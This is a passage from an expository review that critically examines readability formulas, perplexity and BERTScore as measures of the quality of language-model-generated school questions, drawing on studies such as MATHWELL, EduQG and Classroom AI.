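This is much better evidence about cause than a correlation, because the topic and the order of ideas stayed the same across the versions. It also agrees with most of the earlier experiments that Duffy and U'Ren review. In 1962, for example, Coleman compared versions of a section from a psychology textbook that averaged 38.6 and 15.4 words per sentence. That difference in sentence length alone changes the Flesch-Kincaid grade by nine, but its effect on comprehension was only marginally significant. In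 another experiment, Tuinman and Brady taught readers the hard words in a text. The readers' knowledge of the words improved by 20%, but their comprehension of the text didn't.

Formulas may predict comprehension because, as Duffy and U'Ren suggest, "a good writer is a conscientious writer", who uses plain words and short sentences but also organises the material well and gives examples. If so, short sentences in published texts are partly a sign of these other strengths. Splitting the sentences of a badly organised text lowers its grade without improving its organisation or adding examples.

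However, the recruits were adults reading passages of prose, whereas a child who misreads one phrase in a math problem can get the whole answer wrong.

### Wording and performance on math problems

Rewording can help students solve word problems. Walkington, Clinton and Shivraj (2018), in *How Readability Factors Are Differentially Associated With Performance for Students*, describe an experiment in which Abedi and Lord rewrote 20 items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of student achievement. The 1,174 eighth-graders did better on the rewritten items, and students still learning English gained more than native speakers. Scores also improved in a related experiment with 29 items. The rewriting was meant to keep the mathematics the same, so the gains are good evidence that wording affects performance.

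The researchers replaced unfamiliar words that had nothing to do with the mathematics, made passive verbs active, simplified clauses and made abstract statements concrete, but they weren't trying to lower a reading grade. Edits like these can raise a Flesch-Kincaid grade. "The pizza was cut by Ana into 8 slices" has a grade of 5.0. "Ana cut the pizza into 8 slices" has a grade of 5.7. Removing the short words "was" and "by" shortens the sentence, which lowers the grade, but it also raises the average number of syllables per word, which raises the grade by more.

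Walkington and colleagues analysed about 1,000 problems that some 750,000 American fourth- and eighth-graders had solved over almost 20 years. The problems came from the National Assessment and from TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science. They examined whether features such as length, word difficulty and pronouns mattered more for some students than for others. Struggling students in particular appeared to do worse when a text had features that make it harder to process, and better when it had features that make it easier.

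This study is much larger than the experiments, but it provides weaker evidence of cause because nobody changed the wording of the problems. Complicated mathematics often takes complicated language to describe, so a wordy problem may be hard because of its mathematics. Simple wording can also describe difficult mathematics. Walkington and colleagues give the example of two problems that differ only in whether a quantity grows "by 50% every year" or "by 50 every year". The first involves exponential growth and the second linear growth, but a child would find them about equally easy to read.

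In an analysis of 175 fourth-grade TIMSS items, poor readers were more accurate on items that demanded little reading than on those that demanded much, while good readers were about equally accurate on both. This suggests that reading demands contribute to poor readers' errors. Averaging results over a whole class would partly hide this problem, as would testing only strong readers.

The number of words contributed most to the reading demand of those items. FKGL uses only averages and ignores the total word count, so a generated problem can contain a lot of irrelevant detail and still get a low grade. Walkington and colleagues mention a story problem that starts with someone waking up to a flooded basement, though the student only has to compare what two plumbers charge.

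Word length is an unreliable guide to difficulty for these readers too. Martiniello studied six fourth-grade problems that were unusually hard for English learners compared with their classmates. The difficult terms included "chores" and "spelling bee", which many American children learn at home or at school. "Chores", like "yarns" in the Navy passage on rope, has only one syllable. Six problems are too few to show how common this is, but word problems use everyday vocabulary of this kind.

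### Text made to fit a grade

A reading grade becomes less informative when a writer aims for a particular grade. Cachola and colleagues cite work by Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) showing that edits can easily improve the score while barely improving readability. For example, "The lake froze because the air was cold" has a grade of 0.8, but splitting it into "The lake froze. The air was cold." lowers the grade to −2.4. The edit removes "because", the only word showing that the cold air caused the lake to freeze, which may be the main thing a science lesson is meant to teach.

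A language model can learn to make such edits on a large scale. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer students' questions at six levels, from grades 1 and 2 up to adult, because models that were only prompted to write for young children kept writing above their level. Llama 3.1 70B first wrote 54 answers to each question, under instructions that varied the intended grade and the maximum sentence length, from 4 to 20 words. The researchers then sorted the answers into levels by a kind of vote among seven readability formulas, including FKGL and Flesch Reading Ease. They used nearly 1.3 million of these question-and-answer pairs to train a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini for each level.

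The share of answers at the intended level rose by an average of 35.64 percentage points compared with prompting. But the same seven formulas sorted the training data and measured the gain, so a model could have achieved the same result by learning to score well on the formulas without helping any child.

Oh and colleagues also scored the answers with an eighth formula, the Automated Readability Index, which they had not used in training, and found similar gains. But the index combines characters per word with words per sentence, so it is hardly an independent test. A more useful check of accuracy found that the trained models did nearly as well as the original on multiple-choice science questions, which suggests that they lost little knowledge when they were trained to write simply.

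The researchers also asked 208 adults, most of them university students, to judge the output. In one task, participants saw six answers to the same question side by side and assigned each to a different level. Kendall's coefficient between their order and the intended one was 0.76, so they could largely tell the levels apart. However, ranking six versions is easier than judging whether one of them suits a second-grader, and no second-graders took part.

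Some participants doubted that a lower reading grade meant better understanding. One gave the lowest mark for comprehensibility to a clear explanation of part of a computer network because they thought young children would struggle with the concept itself. Participants gave higher marks when the questions already came from the right grade. Oh and colleagues accept that their method "does not fully address conceptual difficulty".

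Filtering by reading grade is simpler than training and closer to what happens to generated questions. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write questions and answers to match US science standards. They kept items only if the Flesch-Kincaid grade was between 5.0 and 9.0 for middle school, or between 5.0 and 13.0 for high school. Their automatic checks removed 4,433 middle-school candidates and 1,770 high-school ones, but these totals also include near-duplicates and items that a language model found inappropriate.

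The lower limit is odd because it rejects items for being too easy to read. "What is an ecosystem service?", one of the high-school questions, has a grade of 7.6. "What is a gene?" has a grade of −2.2, so it would fail a filter that scored only the question, although genes are a suitable topic for middle school. As with the soccer problem, the result depends on a few syllables. Scoring the answer along with the question would give a steadier grade, but that grade would depend largely on text that the student doesn't see before responding.

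A former science teacher on the research team later reviewed 240 of the items that had passed. She found that 236 matched their standards and that none had a wrong answer. She wasn't asked about reading level, so only the formula supports the claim that the items are readable for their grades. She also reviewed no items from outside the permitted range, so her review can't show whether the filter removed worse questions than it kept.

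Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed (2025), in *EDUADAPT*, filtered science questions for grades 1 to 12 without a readability formula. A language model wrote about 166,000 question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia articles, then rated each pair from 1 to 10 for language, fit to the grade, relevance, clarity and fit to the subject. The researchers kept only the 47,734 pairs (about 29%) that scored at least 8 on every criterion.

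Many of the rejected pairs had little wrong with their language. Naeem and colleagues examined a sample of pairs for grades 1 and 2 with overall ratings between 5 and 8. These averaged 8.3 for clarity and 7.9 for language, but only 6.2 for fit to the grade and 5.7 for relevance. In the lower grades, questions like these were often about everyday details rather than science. A reading formula probably wouldn't identify them as poor, because their sentences are simple.

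The model gave these scores to its own work, so Naeem and colleagues had three people with experience in educational content rate 1,000 of the surviving pairs on the same criteria. The average was 8.9 for grades 9 to 12 but only 7.7 for grades 1 and 2, which is below the 8 that a pair needed from the model on every criterion. The model apparently scored questions for the youngest children too highly, and these children are also the least able to cope with a text that is too hard. The reviewers saw only pairs that had passed, so their ratings can't show how many good questions the filter rejected.

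## What does low perplexity say about a question?

Naeem and colleagues asked a language model to rate each question. Perplexity also comes from a language model, but nobody asks the model for a rating. A language model reads a text one token at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To compute perplexity, a program looks up the probability that the scoring model gave to each token that did come next, and averages over the *N* tokens of the text:

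$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. A token of probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a surprisal of 3 bits is as unlikely as calling three coin flips correctly. The four tokens have surprisals of 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, an average of 1.75 bits per token. The perplexity is 2<sup>1.75</sup>, or about 3.4, which means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among 3.4 equally likely tokens. The natural logarithms in the formula give the same perplexity.

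The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1, and there is no upper limit. Ehara puts the average surprisal of an English word at 10.5 bits, a perplexity of about 1,500, for a model that uses only word frequencies and ignores context.

### One text, many values

A perplexity score means little without the name of the model that computed it. The appendix to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* reports that the same set of reading passages has a perplexity of 28.3 under the smallest version of GPT-2, 16.9 under the largest version, and 14.8 under GPT-J, a bigger model of the same general kind.

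The MATHWELL study shows a larger gap. Christ and colleagues computed perplexity with Llama-2 70B, the model they had fine-tuned to make their generator, also called MATHWELL. They scored the problems again with GPT-2 to check that this choice hadn't favoured their generator.

| Generator of the problems | Perplexity under Llama-2 70B | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MATHWELL | 2.44 | 9.90 |
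| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.50 | 10.68 |
| Llama-2 70B | 2.52 | 9.97 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.64 | 10.57 |
| MAmmoTH (an open mathematics model) | 2.76 | 11.96 |
| LLEMMA (an open mathematics model) | 3.82 | 15.20 |

The GPT-2 values are about four times as high, but the order is similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The main change is that GPT-4 Turbo drops from second to fourth. In *What Makes My Model Perplexed?*, Miaschi (2021) likewise found that GPT-2's perplexities correlate with sentence likelihoods from BERT, a model with a different design. A ranking of generators may therefore stay similar when the scoring model changes, but perplexity values can't be compared across papers that used different scoring models.

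Models also split text into tokens differently. In the four-token example, the whole text has a probability of 1 in 128. If another model gave it the same probability but split it into seven tokens, the average would be one bit per token and the perplexity would be 2.0. Part of the gap between Llama-2 and GPT-2 may come from this difference in tokenization.

Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the model has little context for predicting their first tokens. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used a large version of GPT-2 to score 2,786 texts from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the values became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Many school questions have fewer than 25 tokens, and MATHWELL's word problems average 55.

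In one of their examples, a sentence about Nero's obsession with popularity has a perplexity of 187.9 alone, and a sentence about his rulings in favour of the lower class has a perplexity of 77.3. Joined together, they score lower than either, at 60.6. These figures imply that the popularity sentence has a perplexity of only about 40 when it follows the other one, which has already mentioned Nero and introduced the topic.

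A question's perplexity also depends on whether the scoring model is given the source passage first. If the question copies its wording from the passage, it becomes very predictable to a model that has the passage, but without the passage the same words might be rare and hard to predict. Researchers therefore need to report whether the scoring model had the passage.

When Wang and colleagues removed the last punctuation mark from each text, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. A full stop at the end of a sentence is easy to predict, so including it lowers the average number of bits per token. Adding a fifth, fully predictable token to the four-token example lowers its perplexity from 3.4 to 2.6. A script that strips the question marks from one set of questions but not from another could therefore create a difference in perplexity between them.

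### What makes a question predictable

Correct grammar lowers perplexity, so researchers use perplexity to measure fluency. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue web pages, picking each token at random according to its probability. This method occasionally selects a very unlikely token, and the results were often incoherent, with invented words such as "umidauda". The generated text had a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human text from the same source. A very high perplexity can therefore reveal broken text. But current question generators rarely write broken sentences, as the near-perfect fluency ratings in the *QGEval* study showed.

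The lowest values in the experiment came from some of the worst text. The table compares several ways of choosing each token.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share of texts that ended in a loop | HUSE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
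| Random choice among the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Random choice among the tokens that make up 95% of the probability | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Random choice among all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

Holtzman and colleagues argue that a generator should aim for the perplexity of human text rather than the lowest possible value. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing keeps including words a reader couldn't have guessed. The numbers in a word problem are a good example. A reader couldn't predict that the team in the soccer problem has 32 players, but a student needs that number to solve the problem.

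HUSE, the score in the last column, measures how hard it is to tell generated text from human text. One of its two inputs is the probability that the language model gives the text, so the score partly assumes that human-like perplexity is best. The loops are more convincing evidence, because anyone can see that they are bad. But they came from a 2019 model writing passages of up to 200 tokens, and a current model writing a single question is unlikely to get stuck in one.

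Milder repetition lowers perplexity too. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last five tokens of each text once, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 50, and with 12 repetitions it fell to 8. Word problems repeat words for good reason, as in the soccer problem, which uses "team", "has" and "legs" twice each in 18 words. This repetition is probably part of why their perplexities are low, but it doesn't indicate whether they are good problems.

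Stock phrasing has a similar effect. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that language models of the time overused common tokens and underused rare ones. In one test, 62% of the tokens that a model predicted had already appeared in the previous 128 words, compared with 49% of the tokens in the human text. Ending every problem with "How many does she have in total?" lowers the perplexity of the text, but it also makes a worksheet monotonous, even though each problem may be good on its own.

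A text can also score low because the scoring model has memorised it, which would lower the score of a generated question that copies a well-known one. But being in the training data doesn't guarantee a low score. Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neural Language Model Perplexity Related to Readability?*, scored five sets of Italian sentences. One set came from a web collection in the scoring model's training data, yet it had the highest average perplexity of the five, about 3,900.

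Finally, a scoring model tends to find text predictable if a related model wrote it, or if the two models learned from similar data. Holtzman and colleagues scored GPT-2's text with GPT-2 itself, and the MATHWELL study used Llama-2 to score problems by MATHWELL, a further-trained copy of Llama-2. MATHWELL's problems also had the lowest average perplexity when GPT-2 scored them, which is fairly reassuring, but the average was only 0.07 below that of ordinary Llama-2's problems. The GPT-2 check also can't rule out an advantage from stock phrasing, which would lower perplexity under any scoring model. Christ and colleagues had trained MATHWELL partly on 1,906 approved problems by an earlier version of the model, which may have made its style more uniform.

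Of these causes of low perplexity, only correct grammar clearly makes a question better, so low perplexity alone doesn't show that a question is good. In the MATHWELL study, the human-written GSM8K problems had an average perplexity of 4.05 under Llama-2, and the teacher-approved generated problems averaged 2.44. Christ and colleagues conclude from these perplexities and from similar BERTScores that the generated problems are "similar to human quality", but the perplexities show a difference from human writing. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the GSM8K problems are longer, which should lower their perplexity.

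### Faults that cost little and good words that cost a lot

Perplexity is an average over the tokens that are present, so it doesn't penalize missing information. For example, a 55-token word problem with a perplexity of 2.44, the MATHWELL average, has about 71 bits in total. Deleting a phrase that gives a necessary number would make the problem unsolvable, like the cookie problem that omits how many batches Maria bakes. But if that phrase accounts for five tokens and 12 bits, and the other tokens keep their probabilities, the perplexity falls to about 2.3.

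A trivial question can also have low perplexity. "Sam has 12 apples. How many apples does Sam have?" is grammatical and repetitive, but it contains its own answer. In the MATHWELL study, between 1% and 16% of the solvable problems from the six generators required no arithmetic.

False statements sometimes raise perplexity, because a model gives a low probability to a word that contradicts a fact found often in its training data. But the effect on the whole question is small. If one token in the 55-token problem becomes a thousand times less probable, that adds 10 bits, and the perplexity rises from 2.44 to about 2.8. A correct but unusual word can add just as much, so perplexity alone can't show whether the extra bits come from a mistake or from the most informative word in the question. For MATHWELL, leaving out the problems that teachers had rejected lowered the average perplexity only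 from 2.44 to 2.43.

Like FKGL, perplexity penalises apt technical terms, but for being rare rather than long. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) measured the surprisal of Spanish nouns under three language models. Children tended to learn nouns with higher surprisal later, with rank correlations from 0.14 to 0.31. But surprisal had no reliable link to the age of learning once the analysis accounted for the nouns' frequency and length, so it seems to reflect mainly how rare a word is. The surrounding words can reduce the penalty. For example, "momentum" is much easier to predict in a question about colliding carts than in one about a bakery.

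### Is a predictable text easier to read?

There is good evidence that people read predictable words faster. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) found that language models' probabilities generally predict reading times better than people's guesses in cloze tests do. In *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), the rank correlation between a word's surprisal and its average reading time is about 0.52. This evidence is probably the best argument for using perplexity on school texts.

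However, a model with lower perplexity isn't necessarily a better guide to reading effort. The correlation in *STRUCTURALCOST* hardly differs between models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and it is 0.51 even for a simple model based on counts of short word sequences. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that lower perplexity goes with better predictions of reading time only up to about 2 billion tokens of training data. Beyond that, models become too good at predicting rare words and constructions. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) also notes that larger models don't necessarily predict reading times better. Reading time is also an incomplete measure of difficulty, because a child can read a problem quickly and still misunderstand it.

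When researchers compare whole sentences or texts, the link between perplexity and readability mostly disappears. Miaschi and colleagues expected easy sentences to have lower perplexities. They tested this on five sets of Italian sentences, using READ-IT, a program that estimates how likely a sentence is to come from a difficult text. The rank correlations between perplexity and READ-IT score ranged from −0.054 to 0.026, which is practically no relationship. "The theft has taken place Thursday night", in their translation, is easy according to READ-IT but has a perplexity of 40,738. A headline-like sentence about a bioethics committee's opposition to euthanasia has the highest possible difficulty score but a perplexity of only 11. READ-IT is an automatic measure, so these results don't show what readers would find hard. The sentences were also short, which makes their perplexities erratic.

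Simple writing can have higher perplexity than advanced academic prose. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, explain that texts simplified with a restricted vocabulary differ from most of what language models are trained on. *Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Approaches to Text Readability* (2019) describes an earlier method that uses this dependence on training data. It scores a text with two models, one trained on adult writing and the other on elementary or abridged writing. A text counts as hard if it is predictable under the adult model but unpredictable under the elementary one. With this method, low perplexity can indicate either a high or a low reading level, depending on which model produced it.

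A newer method combines how unexpected a text's words are with how long its sentences are. Grossman and Chen (2026) tested it in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* on 14 collections of texts in six languages. Half of the collections contain only single sentences. The method didn't consistently beat readability formulas, which are only moderately accurate.

### Low perplexity as evidence of quality

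Some papers on question generation nevertheless treat low perplexity as evidence that their questions are coherent and readable. In *Scalable Educational Question Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, Bulathwela, Muse and Yilmaz (2023) built EduQG, which writes science questions from a passage. They trained T5-small, a small language model from Google, on about 23 million scientific abstracts and then on SQuAD, a set of human-written reading-comprehension questions. They compared EduQG with Leaf, an existing system that was not trained on the abstracts. Both systems wrote questions for passages from SciQ, a collection of human-written science exam questions.

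| Questions | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| SQuAD, written by people | 84.16 |
| SciQ, written by people | 18.74 |
| Leaf | 30.82 |
| EduQG, trained on fewer abstracts | 34.51 |
| EduQG, trained on all the abstracts | 34.36 |
| Leaf, trained further on SciQ questions | 26.43 |
| EduQG, trained further on SciQ questions | 33.88 |

Bulathwela and colleagues planned to accept the generated questions if their perplexity was about the same as that of human-written questions, or lower. The generated questions scored about 31 to 35, far below SQuAD's 84, so the researchers concluded that the questions "inherit coherent language and human readability".

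The human scores are a reason to doubt this. People wrote the questions in both SQuAD and SciQ, yet SQuAD's average perplexity is more than four times SciQ's. The SQuAD questions are unlikely to be that much less coherent. They may contain more names and unusual topics, or a few extreme values may have raised the average. For example, if 99 questions score 20 and one scores 6,400, the average is about 84. A perplexity below SQuAD's average therefore doesn't show that a question is coherent.

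SciQ is the more relevant comparison because the generated questions are based on its passages. Leaf's and EduQG's perplexities are 64% to 84% higher than SciQ's. Bulathwela and colleagues acknowledge the gap but attribute SciQ's low score to academic language, which they say can be "highly advanced and rich". They thus treat low perplexity as a sign of advanced language in the human questions but of readability in the generated ones.

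The paper also cites a few randomly chosen examples as support. One is clear enough: "What is the major muscle that laterally flexes and rotates the head?" But another begins "What help scientists", and a third asks about systems that are "nearly impossible or easy to study as a whole". A fluency measure should detect faults like these, but they don't show up in the averages.

Training on SciQ questions lowered the perplexity of both systems, which Bulathwela and colleagues attribute to the low perplexity of the SciQ questions. This fits the idea that the systems picked up SciQ's style, whether or not their questions became more useful. Bulathwela and colleagues don't name the scoring model or say whether it was given the passage. That could matter a lot for the muscle question, since most of its wording comes from the passage. The conclusion may still be right for most of the questions,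 but only readers could confirm it. Bulathwela and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a gap.

Degiovanni and Cabot make the same inference in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Exam Generation* (2025), which compares 16 language models and reuses the EduQG team's code for the metrics. The models wrote questions for 1,000 SciQ passages, sometimes with the intended answer included in the prompt. For the best model from each of four families, the questions' average perplexity was between 7.3 and 12.4, compared with 18.74 for the human questions. Degiovanni and Cabot report this under "linguistic quality" and conclude that the generated questions are coherent and "likely to be human-readable".

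The human exam questions had higher perplexity than the questions from all four models. If lower perplexity always meant a more coherent question, the human questions would be the least coherent. By Holtzman and colleagues' standard, the same scores would mean that the generated questions are too predictable. The scores alone don't show which interpretation is right.

Perplexity also doesn't consistently rise or fall with similarity to the human questions. When the prompt included the intended answer, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced 85 of the human questions exactly and had a perplexity of 12.4, the highest of the four models. Without the answer, it reproduced only 23, and its perplexity fell to 7.3, the lowest of all. GPT-3.5 Turbo also reproduced far fewer questions without the answer (22, down from 75), but its perplexity rose slightly, from 9.5 to 10.7.

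### Predicting how students will do

A question's wording is a weak predictor of how many students will answer it correctly. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used text embeddings to predict the difficulty of mathematics items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The predictions' rank correlations with students' actual results ranged from −0.04 to 0.36, depending on the grade and embedding type.

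A language model's uncertainty about the answer is more useful than its uncertainty about the wording. In *Are You Doubtful?*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine open models, usually with the options in ten different orders. They recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option and how often it chose that option. Both measures are different from the question's perplexity. "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" is a very predictable sentence, but a small model may be quite unsure of the answer.

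For 819 questions from a university course in biopsychology, guessing the average success rate for every question gave a typical error of 16.7 percentage points. A statistical model that used only the text reduced the error to 14.8 points, and adding the language models' uncertainty reduced it to 13.6. On a set of English reading questions, the text alone didn't help (18.4 points, compared with 18.3 for guessing the average), but text and uncertainty together reduced the error to 16.5. Even so, a typical error of 14 to 17 points is too large to estimate a single question's difficulty precisely.

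The method only works if the models can answer the questions but aren't certain of their answers. Zotos and colleagues expected it to do worse on questions for younger students, because even small models answered primary-school questions with confidence. They also hadn't tested it on mathematical reasoning. For both reasons, its value for elementary word problems is doubtful.

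## What does BERTScore compare, and what can it miss in a question?

BERTScore compares two texts using a language model's embeddings, whereas perplexity is calculated from a model's predictions. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to compare machine-generated translations and image captions with human-written ones. BLEU, the usual score for translations at the time, counts the words and short phrases that two texts share, so a good translation can score low if its wording differs from the reference. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars".

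### How the matching works

The scoring model processes the generated text and the reference separately and produces an embedding for each token. These embeddings depend on context, so "change" has different embeddings in a problem about coins and a question about the climate. BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every token in one text and every token in the other. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

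For each token, the program keeps only the similarity to its closest match in the other text. Precision is the average of these values over the generated text, and recall is the average over the reference. F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j s_{ij} \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i s_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between token *i* of the generated text, which has *m* tokens, and token *j* of the reference, which has *n*. Suppose the generated text has two tokens and the reference has three:

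| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated token A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Generated token B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The closest matches for the generated tokens A and B have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, so precision is 0.85. The closest matches for the three reference tokens have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so recall is 0.73, and F1 is 0.79. Recall is lower because neither generated token is very similar to the third reference token. Its closest match is B, which is also the closest match for the second reference token, because BERTScore chooses each match separately.

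An optional setting weights each token by the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it, so rare tokens count for more. With 100 references, a token that appears in all of them has a weight of 0, one that appears in ten has 2.3, and one that appears in a single reference has 4.6, before a small correction for unseen tokens. If the third reference token in the example had three times the weight of each of the others, recall would fall from 0.73 to 0.64. In Zhang and colleagues' translation tests, the weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes didn't help at all. It seems sensible for word problems, though, because an unusual number would count for more than "how many".

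### Tests on translations and captions

The main test of BERTScore used translations from 149 systems, which people had already rated. For German to English, the average BERTScores of 16 systems correlated with the human ratings at 0.999, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. Single sentences were much harder to judge. Kendall's rank correlation for German to English was 0.55 for BERTScore and 0.42 for BLEU, and for Chinese to English it was only 0.26 and 0.18. BERTScore did better than BLEU on single sentences in all 14 translation directions.

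Comparisons of whole systems were less dependable when they included few systems, as many studies of question generators do. With only five systems translating from Turkish to English, the correlation for BERTScore's F1 was 0.50, lower than BLEU's 0.66.

For image captions, BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 differed greatly in how well they matched human judgments. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 captioning systems by the share of captions that people considered at least as good as a human one. Recall correlated with this share at 0.89, F1 at 0.32 and precision at −0.11. Perhaps people minded a missing object more than an unnecessary detail. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 because it was the most reliable of the three for translation, and the word-problem papers also report F1.

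The closest test of questions in "BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" used pairs from Quora, a question-and-answer website. Some pairs asked the same thing in different words, and others were only related. Each metric was judged by how often it scored a random pair with the same meaning above a random pair that was only related, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.76 and BLEU 0.71. In a harder version, words were swapped to change the meaning, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore fell to 0.69 and BLEU to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

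These results support the main argument for BERTScore, that it handles paraphrase better than scores based on shared words. However, it still gets about three in ten of the hard comparisons wrong. A word problem can depend on this kind of difference, because "Ana has 5 more apples than Ben" and "Ben has 5 more apples than Ana" lead to different answers.

None of the paper's tests used school material. A translation has to keep the meaning of its source, so its closeness to a good human translation is nearly the same as its quality, but a question can be good without resembling another question. Jaldi and colleagues still cite this paper to support their use of BERTScore on questions.

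### Four different comparisons

In its original use, BERTScore compares a generated question with a reference question that somebody wrote for the same passage. A high score then means the two are close in wording or meaning.

In their two word-problem studies, Christ and colleagues compare generated problems with a whole collection, GSM8K in the MATHWELL study and part of ASDIV in the EDUMATH study. One of MATHWELL's training problems is about how many outfits Barbie has in three colours, and GSM8K has no natural counterpart. The average score over such comparisons probably depends mostly on what nearly all word problems share, such as names, numbers and "how many". Christ and colleagues found that the averages for six generators ranged only from 84.0 to 84.6.

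They also compare the problems in a collection with one another. This within-set BERTScore is high when the problems are alike, whether they are all good or all bad. Human-written collections are the baseline, and a generated set that scores higher is less varied, at least by this measure.

In their study of small language models, Jaldi and colleagues compare each question with the prompt used to generate it, to see whether the question stays on topic. They call this measure BERTScore, but they compute it with sentence embeddings, which represent a whole text as one list of numbers and do not match tokens. The small models scored between 65 and 69 with the two simplest kinds of prompt and between 72 and 79 with the more detailed ones. The questions may have followed the detailed prompts more closely, but those prompts also contained more educational wording for a question to resemble, and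 a model that simply repeated its prompt would get the highest score.

The same study treats a high BERTScore between questions on one topic at successive Bloom levels as a sign of consistency, whereas in a set of word problems a high score is a sign of sameness. The figures are also hard to interpret. For the small models, Jaldi and colleagues report an average F1 of 82.5, an average precision of 69.8 and an average recall of 68.4. An ordinary F1 can't be higher than the average of its precision and recall, so the 82.5 must be something else. There were 17 topics, and nearly all the results for each model and prompt are multiples of one seventeenth, such as 76% and 82%. The 82.5 is therefore probably the percentage of topics that passed some cut-off.

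### Why the same problems can score 84.5 and 73.1

In theory a BERTScore can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but in practice scores fall in a much narrower range, and many papers multiply them by 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the way models arrange their embeddings. To make the scores easier to read, they offer a rescaled version. They averaged the scores of a million pairs of random sentences from the web to get a baseline *b*, and then converted each score *x* to

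$$\frac{x-b}{1-b}$$

With a baseline of 0.80, for example, a score of 0.85 becomes 0.25 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. Rescaling doesn't change how the texts rank. Two random word problems will usually still score above zero, because they have more in common than the random web sentences used to set the baseline.

A paper can contain both raw and rescaled scores. *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports average BERTScores of about 87 to 94 for various sources of questions, but scores of 49 and 54 for two individual questions. The individual scores have presumably been rescaled. A reader who took all the scores as percentages of similarity would think that those two questions were exceptionally far from their references.

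The score also depends on which model produces the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 models and found no configuration that was clearly best in every case, though they recommend a large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for English. Each layer of a model produces different embeddings, and the researchers picked the best layer using human ratings of translations. That layer may not be the best one for word problems.

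The software can print a line that records these choices. In an example from Hyperskill, a site that teaches programming, two sentences about how much of the Earth the sea covers have an F1 of 0.952. The line gives the software version and shows that the embeddings came from layer 5 of a small model called DistilBERT, without extra weight for rare tokens. A score published without this information is hard to compare with any other.

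The within-set scores in the MATHWELL and EDUMATH papers illustrate the problem. Both papers score the same six collections of word problems.

| Collection | MATHWELL paper | EDUMATH paper |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 84.0 | 73.1 |
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| MathInstruct GSM8K | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| MATHWELL's teacher-approved set | 85.2 | 73.1 |
| ASDIV | 85.5 | 73.6 |
| SVAMP | 86.1 | 75.9 |

GSM8K has 8,792 problems with an average length of 67.0 tokens in both papers, so the problems evidently didn't change. Neither paper's main text names the scoring model or mentions rescaling. Rescaling alone can't explain the difference, because it would keep the collections in the same order, whereas the teacher-approved set is 0.6 points above MathInstruct GSM8K in one paper and 0.1 points below it in the other.

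The most likely cause is a different scoring model or layer, but the choice of pairs may also have contributed. GSM8K contains nearly 39 million possible pairs. Scoring all of them at the 192.5 pairs a second that Zhang and colleagues report would take more than two days, so a researcher might well use a sample instead.

Within-set BERTScores from the MATHWELL and EDUMATH papers can't be compared. MATHWELL reports 85.4 for problems by GPT-4 Turbo, and EDUMATH reports 75.2 for problems by the newer GPT-4o, but the lower score doesn't mean that GPT-4o writes more varied problems.

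### Broken questions with high scores

Even with the best settings, BERTScore averages over tokens, and a single wrong token can spoil a question. Take the reference problem "Maria has 12 apples. She gives 5 apples to Sam. How many apples does she have left?" If a generator writes "some apples" instead of "5 apples", the problem has no definite answer. If it writes "15 apples", Maria gives away more than she has. Both versions still match the reference in 16 of its 17 words.

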